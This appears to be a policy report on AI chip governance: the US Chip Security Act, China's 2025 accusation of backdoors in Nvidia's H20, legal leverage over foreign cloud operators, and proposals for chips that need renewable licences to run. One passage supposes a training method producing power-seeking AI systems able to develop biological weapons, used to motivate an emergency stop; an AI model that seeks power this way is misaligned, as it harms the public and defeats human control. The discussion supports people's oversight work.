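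The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to increase the number of licences that Commerce denies. This is the only official estimate of the bill's effect on licences, and it suggests that the bill won't make exports easier, at least at first. The office made the estimate while calculating fines and did not forecast total US chip sales.

### Industry's objections and Nvidia's private view

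The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, doubted whether the bill's tracking measures were feasible. Rehman suspects that its lobbying is the main reason for the longer deadlines, though this is a guess.

Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia privately told him that tracking was feasible. MIT Technology Review reported his account on 12 November 2026, according to Newsroom America. Foster has an interest in making the objection that tracking is infeasible look insincere, and his account doesn't establish what other chip companies could do. But less than three weeks after that report, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, a strange decision if its engineers thought tracking couldn't be done.

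In its reported answer, Nvidia addressed tracking and did not say it could disable its chips remotely. Foster plans a separate bill on remote disablement that would require chips to have a renewable licence to run.

Feasibility was probably the weakest of the industry's objections. A more serious one is that foreign customers may not trust chips that the US government can monitor. In July, China's government denounced the bill and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Buyers outside China have fewer alternatives to American chips. Huawei supplied only about 3% of new AI computing power in late 2025, so distrust is more likely to reduce American companies' sales in five years than next year.

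The June amendment addresses this risk. Commerce would have to compare American chips with foreign competitors every year. It could waive the bill's requirements, but only if it found that they burdened American companies too much, that they were against the national security interest, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. Because these conditions are so demanding, Commerce is unlikely to use the waiver often.

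Nvidia argued in 2025 that building controls into chips would help hackers. How strong this objection is depends on the method. It is a good argument against a kill switch, because anyone who stole the means of sending the command could stop many data centers at once. It is much weaker against a network check, which uses a signing function that recent Nvidia chips already have, and an audit adds no new code. All three methods could still produce sensitive records, and a hacker who stole Commerce's register would learn where thousands of valuable machines are.

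Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, objected to putting any chip controls in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets US defence policy, and warned of harm to the American AI chip industry.

### The route through the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 with broad support from both parties. *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote.

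Its supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Negotiators from the two chambers had to agree on a final text.

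Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include three bills in the defense bill and might release the text within days. The final wording could still differ from the June amendment, especially on reporting and kill switches.

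The other two bills concern sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licences for advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including ASML's. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, said the aim of the Chip Security Act is that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

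The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. Late changes are possible, though, and Nvidia has successfully lobbied against a chip-export measure before. In 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act with White House support, and Congress left that act out of the defence bill.

### Leverage over data centers without a feature in the chip

Location checks don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia and training its model on them over the internet. US officials had long treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export, because no controlled goods cross a border.

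The Commerce Department's rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, address this gap. They also require licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter article, reports that Commerce formally repealed a January 2025 rule at the same time and exempted US-headquartered companies in five hubs. The Biden-era rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, but the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

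A licence can give a government power over how people use a chip long after delivery. For example, a Malaysian neocloud might want to buy 10,000 B300s, worth about $430 million. Commerce could approve the sale on the condition that the neocloud keeps records of its customers, allows inspections and refuses service to certain kinds of user. If officials later objected to a customer, the neocloud could close that customer's account in minutes. This would stop the customer's AI as effectively as a shutdown command from Nvidia, but the chips would soon be serving other customers.

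To do this, Commerce would need the neocloud to obey, but it wouldn't need a secret feature, a signing key or Nvidia's help. Wilful violations of the export-control law can each bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Commerce can also prohibit companies from supplying a violator with American goods, which would cut a neocloud off from new chips and spare parts. A neocloud that plans to stay in business for several years can't easily ignore these threats, even if no American official can enter its data center.

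The AI Overwatch Act would add to this power. According to Faisal, it includes language aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers. Restrictions in an act of Congress would be harder to reverse than the November rules, which Commerce can amend on its own. The January 2025 rule formally lasted less than two years, so the terms on which a foreign company uses its chips may change more than once before the chips wear out.

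Legal pressure works more slowly and more openly than a kill switch would. The Commerce Department has to tell the operator what it wants, and the operator can delay, leak the order or go to court. The host government can also forbid the operator to comply. A 1996 European Union law prohibits European companies from obeying certain US sanctions, but many large companies left Iran anyway when the United States restored sanctions in 2018, because access to the American market mattered more to them. Malaysia or Brazil might be even less able to persuade a neocloud to defy the United States.

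American cloud companies are even easier for the US government to control. Under emergency sanctions law, the president can directly order them to stop serving particular people or organisations, wherever the machines are. The exemption for US-headquartered companies therefore increases American leverage, even though it removes paperwork. If an Indonesian neocloud has to wait for a licence and an American competitor in Jakarta doesn't, more Indonesian customers will probably choose the American company. The certification option in the Chip Security Act would have a similar effect.

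Commerce has much less power over a bank in Jakarta that runs its own models on chips it already owns. Commerce could refuse the bank new chips and might find out exactly where the old ones were, but it couldn't disable them unless someone had built in a way to do so.

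## China's 2025 accusation of backdoors in the Nvidia H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Such backdoors, if real, might have let Nvidia or the US government switch off much of China's AI from abroad. The regulator's statement reported no test of the chip. It relied on a proposal by US lawmakers and on remarks by unnamed American experts, who were probably talking about what Nvidia could build. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, though it had no good way to prove this to a suspicious buyer. The Chinese government later restricted Nvidia chips that were much better than the H20, and its wish to depend less on the United States explains this better than fear of backdoors does.

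### A chip designed around export limits

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the new limits, according to Reuters' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The H20 is from the same Hopper generation as the H100 but has only about a fifth of its computing power. Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast, so the chip was still good at running trained models.

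Some Americans thought even the H20 was too good to sell to China. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* urged the Commerce Department to stop the shipments and to track AI chips after export. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which amounted to a ban. In July the government promised to grant licences. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, connects this reversal to a deal over Chinese exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. It also reports an order for 300,000 H20s. By August the government also wanted 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China, a fee that the chip experts Lennart Heim and Chris Miller discussed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

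Many people in China were unenthusiastic about the H20's return. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, attributes much of this to remarks by US cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick. They had called the H20 outdated and said selling it could limit Huawei's growth in China. The Chinese commerce ministry denied that it had asked for the chip.

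### What the regulator alleged

The week before the summons, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of certain countries. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips, devices or software might contain planted backdoors, which a manufacturer could use to turn on a microphone or collect data.

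The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), gave its reasons in a short statement that Geopolitechs translated in full. The CAC claimed that serious security problems had recently been found in Nvidia's chips, but didn't specify them. It noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, a reference to the Chip Security Act and related proposals. It also cited experts "in the US AI field" who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

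"Mature" could mean that the H20 contained these technologies, or only that Nvidia knew how to build them. *China Daily* kept the ambiguity in English, reporting that the technologies "have matured", but other reports did not. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) described them as "built into the chip". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a report saying the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking". The CAC encouraged the stronger reading by asking Nvidia to explain the H20's backdoors as if they existed, but the reasons it gave support only the weaker one.

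A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review, which the CAC had not opened into Nvidia when it issued the summons. The CAC had opened one into the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023, and Micron failed it seven weeks later. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them.

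The next day Nvidia faced a demand for "convincing security proofs" in a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that one of the younger editors at the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had posted it on the social network WeChat and that the newspaper had never printed it. Many news organisations had attributed it to the newspaper, but its chatty style is not one the paper uses for statements of the leadership's views. The China Media Project interpreted the post as a way to make Nvidia uncomfortable without committing the leadership to a position.

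### Who the American experts probably were

The closest published match for the CAC's unnamed experts appears in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025). Bill Foster, the Democratic congressman who supports compulsory location checks, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. The CAC might also have counted Foster as an expert, since he is a physicist who has designed chips.

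But the agreement between Foster and the experts was about tracking. Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting without a valid licence, which Reuters described as more complex. He said it was time to ask chip companies, "How would you actually implement this?", which suggests he didn't think Nvidia had already done it.

In a more detailed talk published at the end of May (Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*), Foster said the new bill would require location checks but only order a study of expiring licences. He had read Nvidia's public manuals to see whether such licences could work, and was unsure whether a debugging mode would let owners bypass the chip's secure start-up. He thought Nvidia would have to remove any such bypass from exported chips. Foster was therefore describing a feature he hoped Nvidia would add.

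On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2025), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, named Foster in an article on how the United States could put backdoors in chips. It credited him with the view that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "mature", the same word that the CAC had used. The article overstated his bill by claiming that it would force American companies to install "backdoors". Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) had already mentioned the bill as background to the summons. The CAC's statement named nobody, so it is still an inference, though a fairly safe one, that Foster was one of its sources.

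Yuyuan Tantian also named a policy paper, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2024) proposed "on-chip governance", features that would let governments check or limit how people use AI chips. It noted that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the necessary features. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the paper, was among the people Reuters quoted in May, so he could also plausibly be one of the American experts the accusation cited. Fist told Reuters that tracking could show which country a chip was in.

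### The parts of a kill switch

CNAS was right that many of the parts needed to make an H20 refuse to run without permission exist. The chip would need a secret key to identify it, a start-up process that rejects unsigned firmware, and a clock that its owner couldn't reset. Nvidia's Hopper chips have the first two, and Foster said that Nvidia's modules also contain a trusted clock. But the chip would also need firmware that checked for a licence and kept the chip from running without one, and somebody would have to issue the licences. Neither Foster nor CNAS reported finding such firmware in an Nvidia product.

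Apple uses the same parts to keep unauthorised software off iPhones, and Nvidia uses them to protect customers' data in rented machines. Yuyuan Tantian told its readers that Nvidia's chips had most of the functions required for on-chip governance, but that some were "not yet activated". Activating them would require someone to write new firmware, sign it with Nvidia's key and get it onto the chips, so the phrase understates the work involved.

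The Chinese government had a reasonable worry about the future, because American politicians were openly proposing controls and Nvidia could deliver them in an update or a later chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a location check would not be a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden and undocumented, and the chip's owner would control the checking software. The distinction is fair, but it may not reassure Chinese officials much if the US government can make the software a condition of sale.

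Yuyuan Tantian's article described several ways in which Nvidia could have hidden a kill switch in the H20:

- A circuit in the part of the chip that manages power could cut the supply, or make the voltage unstable, after a set time or at a certain temperature.
- The start-up firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation, then refuse to start or run slowly.
- An update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, could carry an instruction that activated a backdoor or collected files.

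The article suggested that Nvidia could set chips sold to China to fail after 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous use. Chinese companies had been running H20s since 2024, so a timer this short would have stopped those chips long before the summons. The chips could still contain a timer set for five years or a circuit triggered by a signal.

The firmware and update methods are closer to what Nvidia can actually do. An owner could test an update on one machine first, which would reveal a restriction that took effect immediately but not one set to activate at a later date.

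A security specialist from the Chinese company Qianxin told Yuyuan Tantian that adding a hardware kill switch during production would be fairly easy, though expensive. Yuyuan Tantian's article also made the good point that Nvidia sold the H20 almost only in China, so a switch would hardly affect anyone outside China. But the article described what Nvidia could have done, and included no test of an actual H20.

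### Nvidia's denials and the Clipper chip

On the day of the summons, Nvidia denied in a statement to the Associated Press that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control" them (Fortune, 2025). On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer post in English and Chinese, which denied that kill switches existed and said that no one should build them.

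Nvidia's post was partly addressed to Washington. It criticised "pundits and policymakers" who wanted to require kill switches, and according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the post's main historical example was aimed at US lawmakers. Nvidia had a commercial interest both in denying that its chips had backdoors and in opposing a kill-switch requirement. A backdoor would drive away Chinese buyers, and even a US law that openly required one would make foreign customers suspicious.

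The example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government kept a copy in two halves at two separate agencies. An investigator with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. To make this possible, each call began with a block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's key, encrypted. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could replace this block with a false one. The receiving chip checked the block with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a false block would pass after about 65,000 random attempts on average. The users would still have strong encryption, but the government couldn't listen. Few people bought devices with the chip, and the government soon gave up on it.

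Nvidia uses this history to argue that built-in controls create single points of failure, where one flaw or stolen secret compromises every device. It points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems use its GPUs. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

The Clipper chip supports the argument less well than Nvidia suggests. Blaze's method let users escape surveillance but didn't let criminals listen to other people's calls, so it is better evidence that a determined owner can defeat a built-in control. The US government had also announced the chip's access system openly, so the chip's failure is little evidence of whether a company might hide a backdoor.

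Nvidia's denial of backdoors also doesn't cover its power over drivers, signed updates and attestation data. This power isn't a backdoor, because Nvidia documents these systems and mostly needs the owner's cooperation to use them.

In the same post, Nvidia accepted software for monitoring chips if customers used it with their "knowledge and consent", and gave phone-finding apps as an example. Sixteen months later it made its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, so their consent is less voluntary than Nvidia's phrase suggests.

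Reuters noted in May 2025 that Nvidia had publicly said it couldn't track its products after selling them. By December the company had demonstrated software that could locate some of them. The earlier claim may well have been true of the products as customers then used them, but it was a poor guide to what Nvidia could add within months.

### Why a buyer can't confirm that a chip has no backdoor

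Chinese commentators generally described the danger as a possibility. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) reported specialists' views on what would happen if the risks were confirmed. MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025) summarised a state-affiliated outlet's analysis, which warned of surveillance, data theft and interference with AI development, and called for stricter reviews of imported chips. Nvidia's post gave assurances but no test results that outsiders could check.

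The H20 shares much of the H100's design, so the research on the H100 by IBM and Ohio State University makes it unlikely that the H20 needs Nvidia's permission in normal use. But that research can't rule out a dormant feature that someone could activate.

The Chinese government made the accusation without demonstrating a kill switch, which is modest evidence that its engineers hadn't found one. It had thousands of H20s to experiment on, skilled engineers, and a strong motive to embarrass the United States. If those engineers had known of a signal that shut the chip down, they could have proved it by disabling a single H20 in front of journalists.

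Nvidia has a much harder task, because a test can cover only the conditions that somebody thought to try. Suppose a hidden circuit waits for one particular 128-bit number. A buyer who tried a billion numbers a second for ten years would have about this chance of finding it:

$$\frac{10^9 \times 3.2\times10^8}{2^{128}} \approx 10^{-21}$$

That is one in a billion trillion. The chip would pass every performance test in the meantime.

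The buyer could also grind away a chip's layers one by one, photograph them, and work out the circuit from the pictures. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a trigger might use a few thousand of them. The buyer would need Nvidia's design files to compare with the pictures, and would have to trust that Nvidia hadn't included the backdoor in the design. The examination destroys the chip, so the buyer could examine only a sample and would have to infer whether the rest were safe. If someone had altered 1% of a shipment, a buyer who examined 100 randomly chosen chips would have a 37% chance of missing every altered one.

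Attestation doesn't help much with this suspicion, because it confirms that a chip is running firmware Nvidia approved, and the buyer suspects Nvidia. Monitoring the chip's network traffic would catch a regular report to an outside server, but not a function that hasn't started yet.

Nvidia could let Chinese inspectors read its source code and design files in a secure room. Huawei tried something similar in Britain, where a centre supervised by British officials began examining the software in its telecoms equipment in 2010. In 2018 the centre's oversight board could give only limited assurance about the equipment, partly because inspectors couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the network. Inspection made some kinds of deception harder, but it didn't end the dispute over Huawei. In 2020 the British government ordered the company's equipment out of the country's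 5G networks, mainly because of new US sanctions on Huawei.

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage. Running the chips offline blocks remote commands, and testing updates on a few machines first catches some restrictions. If the buyer uses several suppliers, a timer inside one company's chips could disable only part of its computing power. These precautions cost money and reduce performance, but unlike a security proof, they don't require the buyer to trust Nvidia.

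### Trackers in the boxes

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. They hid some in the packaging and others inside the servers. This is separate from the CAC's accusation, though both involve Nvidia chips and secret tracking. The trackers were separate devices that officials added on the way to the customer, and they couldn't stop the chips from running. There were so few that most buyers would never have received one, and a careful buyer could find a tracker by opening the server.

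The trackers do lend credibility to the Chinese fear that American officials might tamper with equipment in transit. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that National Security Agency staff had opened parcels of network equipment and installed surveillance tools before the parcels reached foreign customers. Even a buyer who believes Nvidia's denial could worry that someone tampered with the server after it left the factory.

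### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases of the H20 within weeks of the summons. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), they sent notices to a range of companies and were most insistent about work for the government or national security. Emerging Technology Observatory's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025) noted that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, announced in August that it had enough GPUs and no plans to buy H20s. The digest also reported a surge in revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company.

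The restrictions then spread beyond the H20. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China. In November Reuters reported that the government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips.

The United States responded to China's coolness by offering something better. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip with the same computing power as an H100 and more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) gives an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20. The US government would take 25%, which it collected as a tariff by having the chips pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan. (This detour also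 gave American officials physical access to the chips, which can't have reassured anyone in Beijing who was worried about tampering.)

Almost no H200s reached China for months. Li (2026) reported in July, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that more Chinese companies had US licences but that deliveries were negligible. China let in the first H200s in August, under import licences that it granted case by case to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 under its US licence but had to keep most outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

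By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). By Epoch AI's estimates, they had about 30% as much computing power as all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

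On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that the US government had issued new export rules the day before. The $2.4 billion can't include most of the Hong Kong stockpile, since 600,000 chips for that amount would have cost only $4,000 each.

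### Security fears, bargaining and industrial policy

China's government may have had several reasons for turning companies away from Nvidia, and different officials may have cared about different ones. The events after the summons give some idea of how much each reason mattered.

Real security fears best explain the early guidance, since officials were strictest about government and national security work, where a shutdown or a leak would do the most harm. The CAC was also reacting to actual American proposals. The Daily Star's *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning* treats the location-verification passage in the US AI Action Plan as the trigger for the summons.

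But if Chinese leaders had believed that Hopper chips contained a working kill switch, they would probably have worried about the ones already in the country, including the many smuggled ones. It would also have been strange to let ByteDance and Tencent import thousands of H200s, which are Hopper chips too. Yuyuan Tantian's article weakened its security case by adding that the H20 was slow and used too much electricity. An author with proof of a backdoor would not have needed such ordinary reasons for not buying a chip.

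Trade bargaining could explain the timing. The two governments were negotiating in the summer of 2025, and Chinese officials reduced the value of the American concession by treating the H20 as dangerous and mediocre. If they were holding out for a better chip, they got the H200 in December. But bargaining doesn't explain why they then left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong.

Industrial policy explains this much better. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* observed in 2025 that the American plan to keep China dependent on US technology clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a later debate among Chinese commentators over whether to buy the H200 for a quick gain in AI or refuse it for the sake of long-term independence. The import licences look like a compromise, because they gave the leading AI companies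 some good chips but left most of the mainland market to Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese makers. The requirement to keep most H200s abroad especially supports this explanation, because putting a chip in Malaysia protects Chinese suppliers' business at home but doesn't make a backdoor any less able to expose a Chinese company's data.

Self-reliance is partly a security policy, though, even if the chips have no backdoor. A Chinese company that planned its data centers around Nvidia's chips would have lost access to the H20 in April 2025, regained it in July, and seen the more powerful H200 become available and then unavailable again within a year. These changes resulted from open decisions by the US government and Nvidia about what to sell.

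A strong Chinese chip industry would reduce the world's dependence on one supplier, which makes Diffused AI fragile. The US government could not disable Huawei's chips through Nvidia's firmware. But a Chinese company that switches to Huawei mostly exchanges American influence over its hardware for Chinese influence, and the Chinese government has already shown that it can keep chips from companies that want them.

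## Proposals for chips that need a renewable licence to run

A chip that needed an operating licence would run at full speed only while it had a valid signed permission, and whoever issued the permissions could stop the chip by withholding the next one. This would openly create the power that China's regulator suspected Nvidia of hiding in the H20. No AI chip on sale is publicly known to need a licence for ordinary computing, although Nvidia's virtual-GPU software already works much like this. Many of the necessary parts exist, and the effects would depend heavily on how long the licences lasted and who issued them. Six-month licences would be short enough to make smuggled chips nearly worthless. Stopping a dangerous training run within days would require much shorter licences, which would also help someone who wanted to shut down everyone else's AI.

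### From application to shutdown

Researchers usually call the idea offline licensing. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed it in *Secure, Governable Chips*, the 2024 CNAS paper that Chinese commentators later cited against Nvidia, and so did a group at RAND, a US research organisation. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal design:

1. Each chip has an identity number that its owner can read but can't easily change. The owner sends the numbers to the authority, by email if the machines are offline, and may have to state who will use the chips, where and for what.
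2. For each chip, the authority writes a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of work. It signs the file with its private key.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware, and checks that the file is meant for this chip and has a higher licence number than any it has used before.
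4. The chip permanently records the licence number, so nobody can use the licence twice, and starts counting down the allowance.
5. At zero, the chip looks for another valid licence. If there isn't one, it stops computing.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles. The sample licence permits $10^{15}$ cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in a week. A switched-off chip uses none of the licences it has in reserve, so this limits how much a chip can do but not when. An expiry date would be stricter, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

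In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed GPU slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. Ten thousand such chips would have about the computing power of a hundred licensed ones, which might be enough to run a model for a few users but wouldn't be enough to train a large one.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes refusing to renew a licence as the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the owner can block a command to stop. A licence would also require the owner to keep returning to its issuer after the chip was delivered, much as a bank keeps relying on SWIFT. The issuer would learn from each renewal request that the chip was still in use and, if the licence allowed a set quantity of work, roughly how busy the chip had been.

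### What an H100 has and what it lacks

| Part of the scheme | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| A unique identity and secret key | In the H100 |
| Rejection of unsigned or outdated firmware | In the H100, according to Nvidia's product brief |
| Counters that measure work | In the H100, though Nvidia built them for debugging |
| Protected memory for recording used licences | Apparently in the H100, but the amount of free space isn't public |
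| Firmware that checks for a licence | Not known to exist, but Nvidia could probably add it in an update |
| Limits on connections, enforced by the chip itself | Would need new silicon |
| Thousands of separate locks spread across the chip | Would need new silicon |
| An enclosure that reacts to tampering | Would need new hardware around the chip |

Petrie guessed that a chip company could build a firmware-only prototype in three months and a sturdier version in six. It would probably be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 mining limiter, because it would stop all work.

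A chip's spare memory may limit how short its licences can be. Petrie suggests recording used licences with the same kind of one-way fuses that block old firmware, and thinks a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years could use one licence every 18 days on average, which is enough for monthly licences but not daily ones. The chip could instead generate a random number each time and have the authority sign it, which uses no fuses but means the owner can't collect licences in advance.

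For chips already sold, somebody would have to persuade the owners to install firmware that made their chips less useful. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them, or make the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. An owner who already had enough chips would still have strong reason to refuse. Owners would also have to set their chips to reject older firmware permanently, and prove this by attestation. Even then, if a signed version had a flaw in its licence check, owners could use it indefinitely on any chip not yet set to reject it, much as miners kept using the driver that Nvidia released by mistake.

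The firmware approach is also weak against owners who attack the hardware. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed these features for data centers where customers distrust one another, not to resist an owner who can attack the chip in a laboratory.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed new silicon to deal with this. Thousands of small security blocks would be scattered through the chip, each with its own licence check and each controlling something essential, such as a switch that routes data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

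$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \text{ billion}} = 0.5\%$$

of the transistors in an H100. Ansari thinks the budget for each block is tight, because protection against voltage glitches and against attackers who measure power use would need extra circuitry. A government laboratory could probably still alter individual chips, but it would struggle to do this to thousands.

Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that the controls would take another four years to become widespread. The estimate for adoption now looks too long. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and every maker adopts the design, chips made after the change would provide about 85% of that power within two years.

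### Smugglers, treaties and dangerous training runs

Smuggling is the simplest reason to want licences. A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but the chip still works for whoever has it. With licences, an inspector who found an empty rack could report which chips were missing, and those chips would stop working when their licences were next due for renewal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends licences especially for exports to countries where theft or onward sale is likely. Smugglers could still have a front company apply for renewals, so the authority would need inspections or location checks as well. Petrie also expects chip companies to see a commercial benefit, because governments might let them sell licensed chips to customers who can't buy any today.

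Licences could also help governments verify compliance with a treaty on AI. A government that wanted to cheat could claim that 20,000 of its chips had been lost in a fire and move them to a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this the "missing chips problem". If the other governments could confirm that nobody was issuing licences for those chips, their location would matter much less.

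In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI. Without renewable licences, a country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. Licences would give the agreement leverage over chips the country had already imported.

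The most ambitious aim is to stop AI development that turns out to be dangerous. In Petrie's example, a leading company discovers that a common training method produces power-seeking systems able to develop biological weapons. Regulators could then withhold licences everywhere while they decided how to respond. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) recommends developing offline licensing now, without waiting for more elaborate controls.

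### Thirty days or half a year

Suppose licences last $L$ days and their expiry dates are spread evenly. If the authority stops renewing them, the share of chips that has stopped after $t$ days is

$$\frac{t}{L} \quad \text{for } t \le L$$

| Days after the last renewal | Stopped with 30-day licences | Stopped with 180-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23% | 4% |
| 15 | 50% | 8% |
| 30 | 100% | 17% |
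| 90 | 100% | 50% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% |

If all the licences expired on the same date, every chip would keep running until then, and all would stop together. An owner with one full spare licence for each chip could keep everything running for an extra $L$ days. Petrie would let chips store several licences so that a late renewal didn't interrupt honest work, but also suggests that, before issuing more, authorities ask for proof that the owner has used the old ones.

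Half-year licences would work well against smugglers. A stolen chip would have about 90 days left on average, which is 5% of a five-year working life, so few people would pay much for it. Half-year licences would be of little use in an emergency, since only 4% of chips would have stopped a week after the authority ended renewals. To stop a training run quickly, the authority would need licences that lasted only days.

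Licence length also determines how quickly a would-be ruler who had taken over the licensing office could shut down other owners' chips. With 180-day licences, those owners would have months to buy different chips, go to court or expose what was happening. If licences lasted two days, their chips would all stop within two days, while the ruler's own AI kept working. Nobody has proposed a length that would permit an emergency stop but prevent this abuse, and it is hard to see how one could exist, because both depend on the chips stopping quickly. Changing who signs the licences is a more plausible way to prevent abuse.

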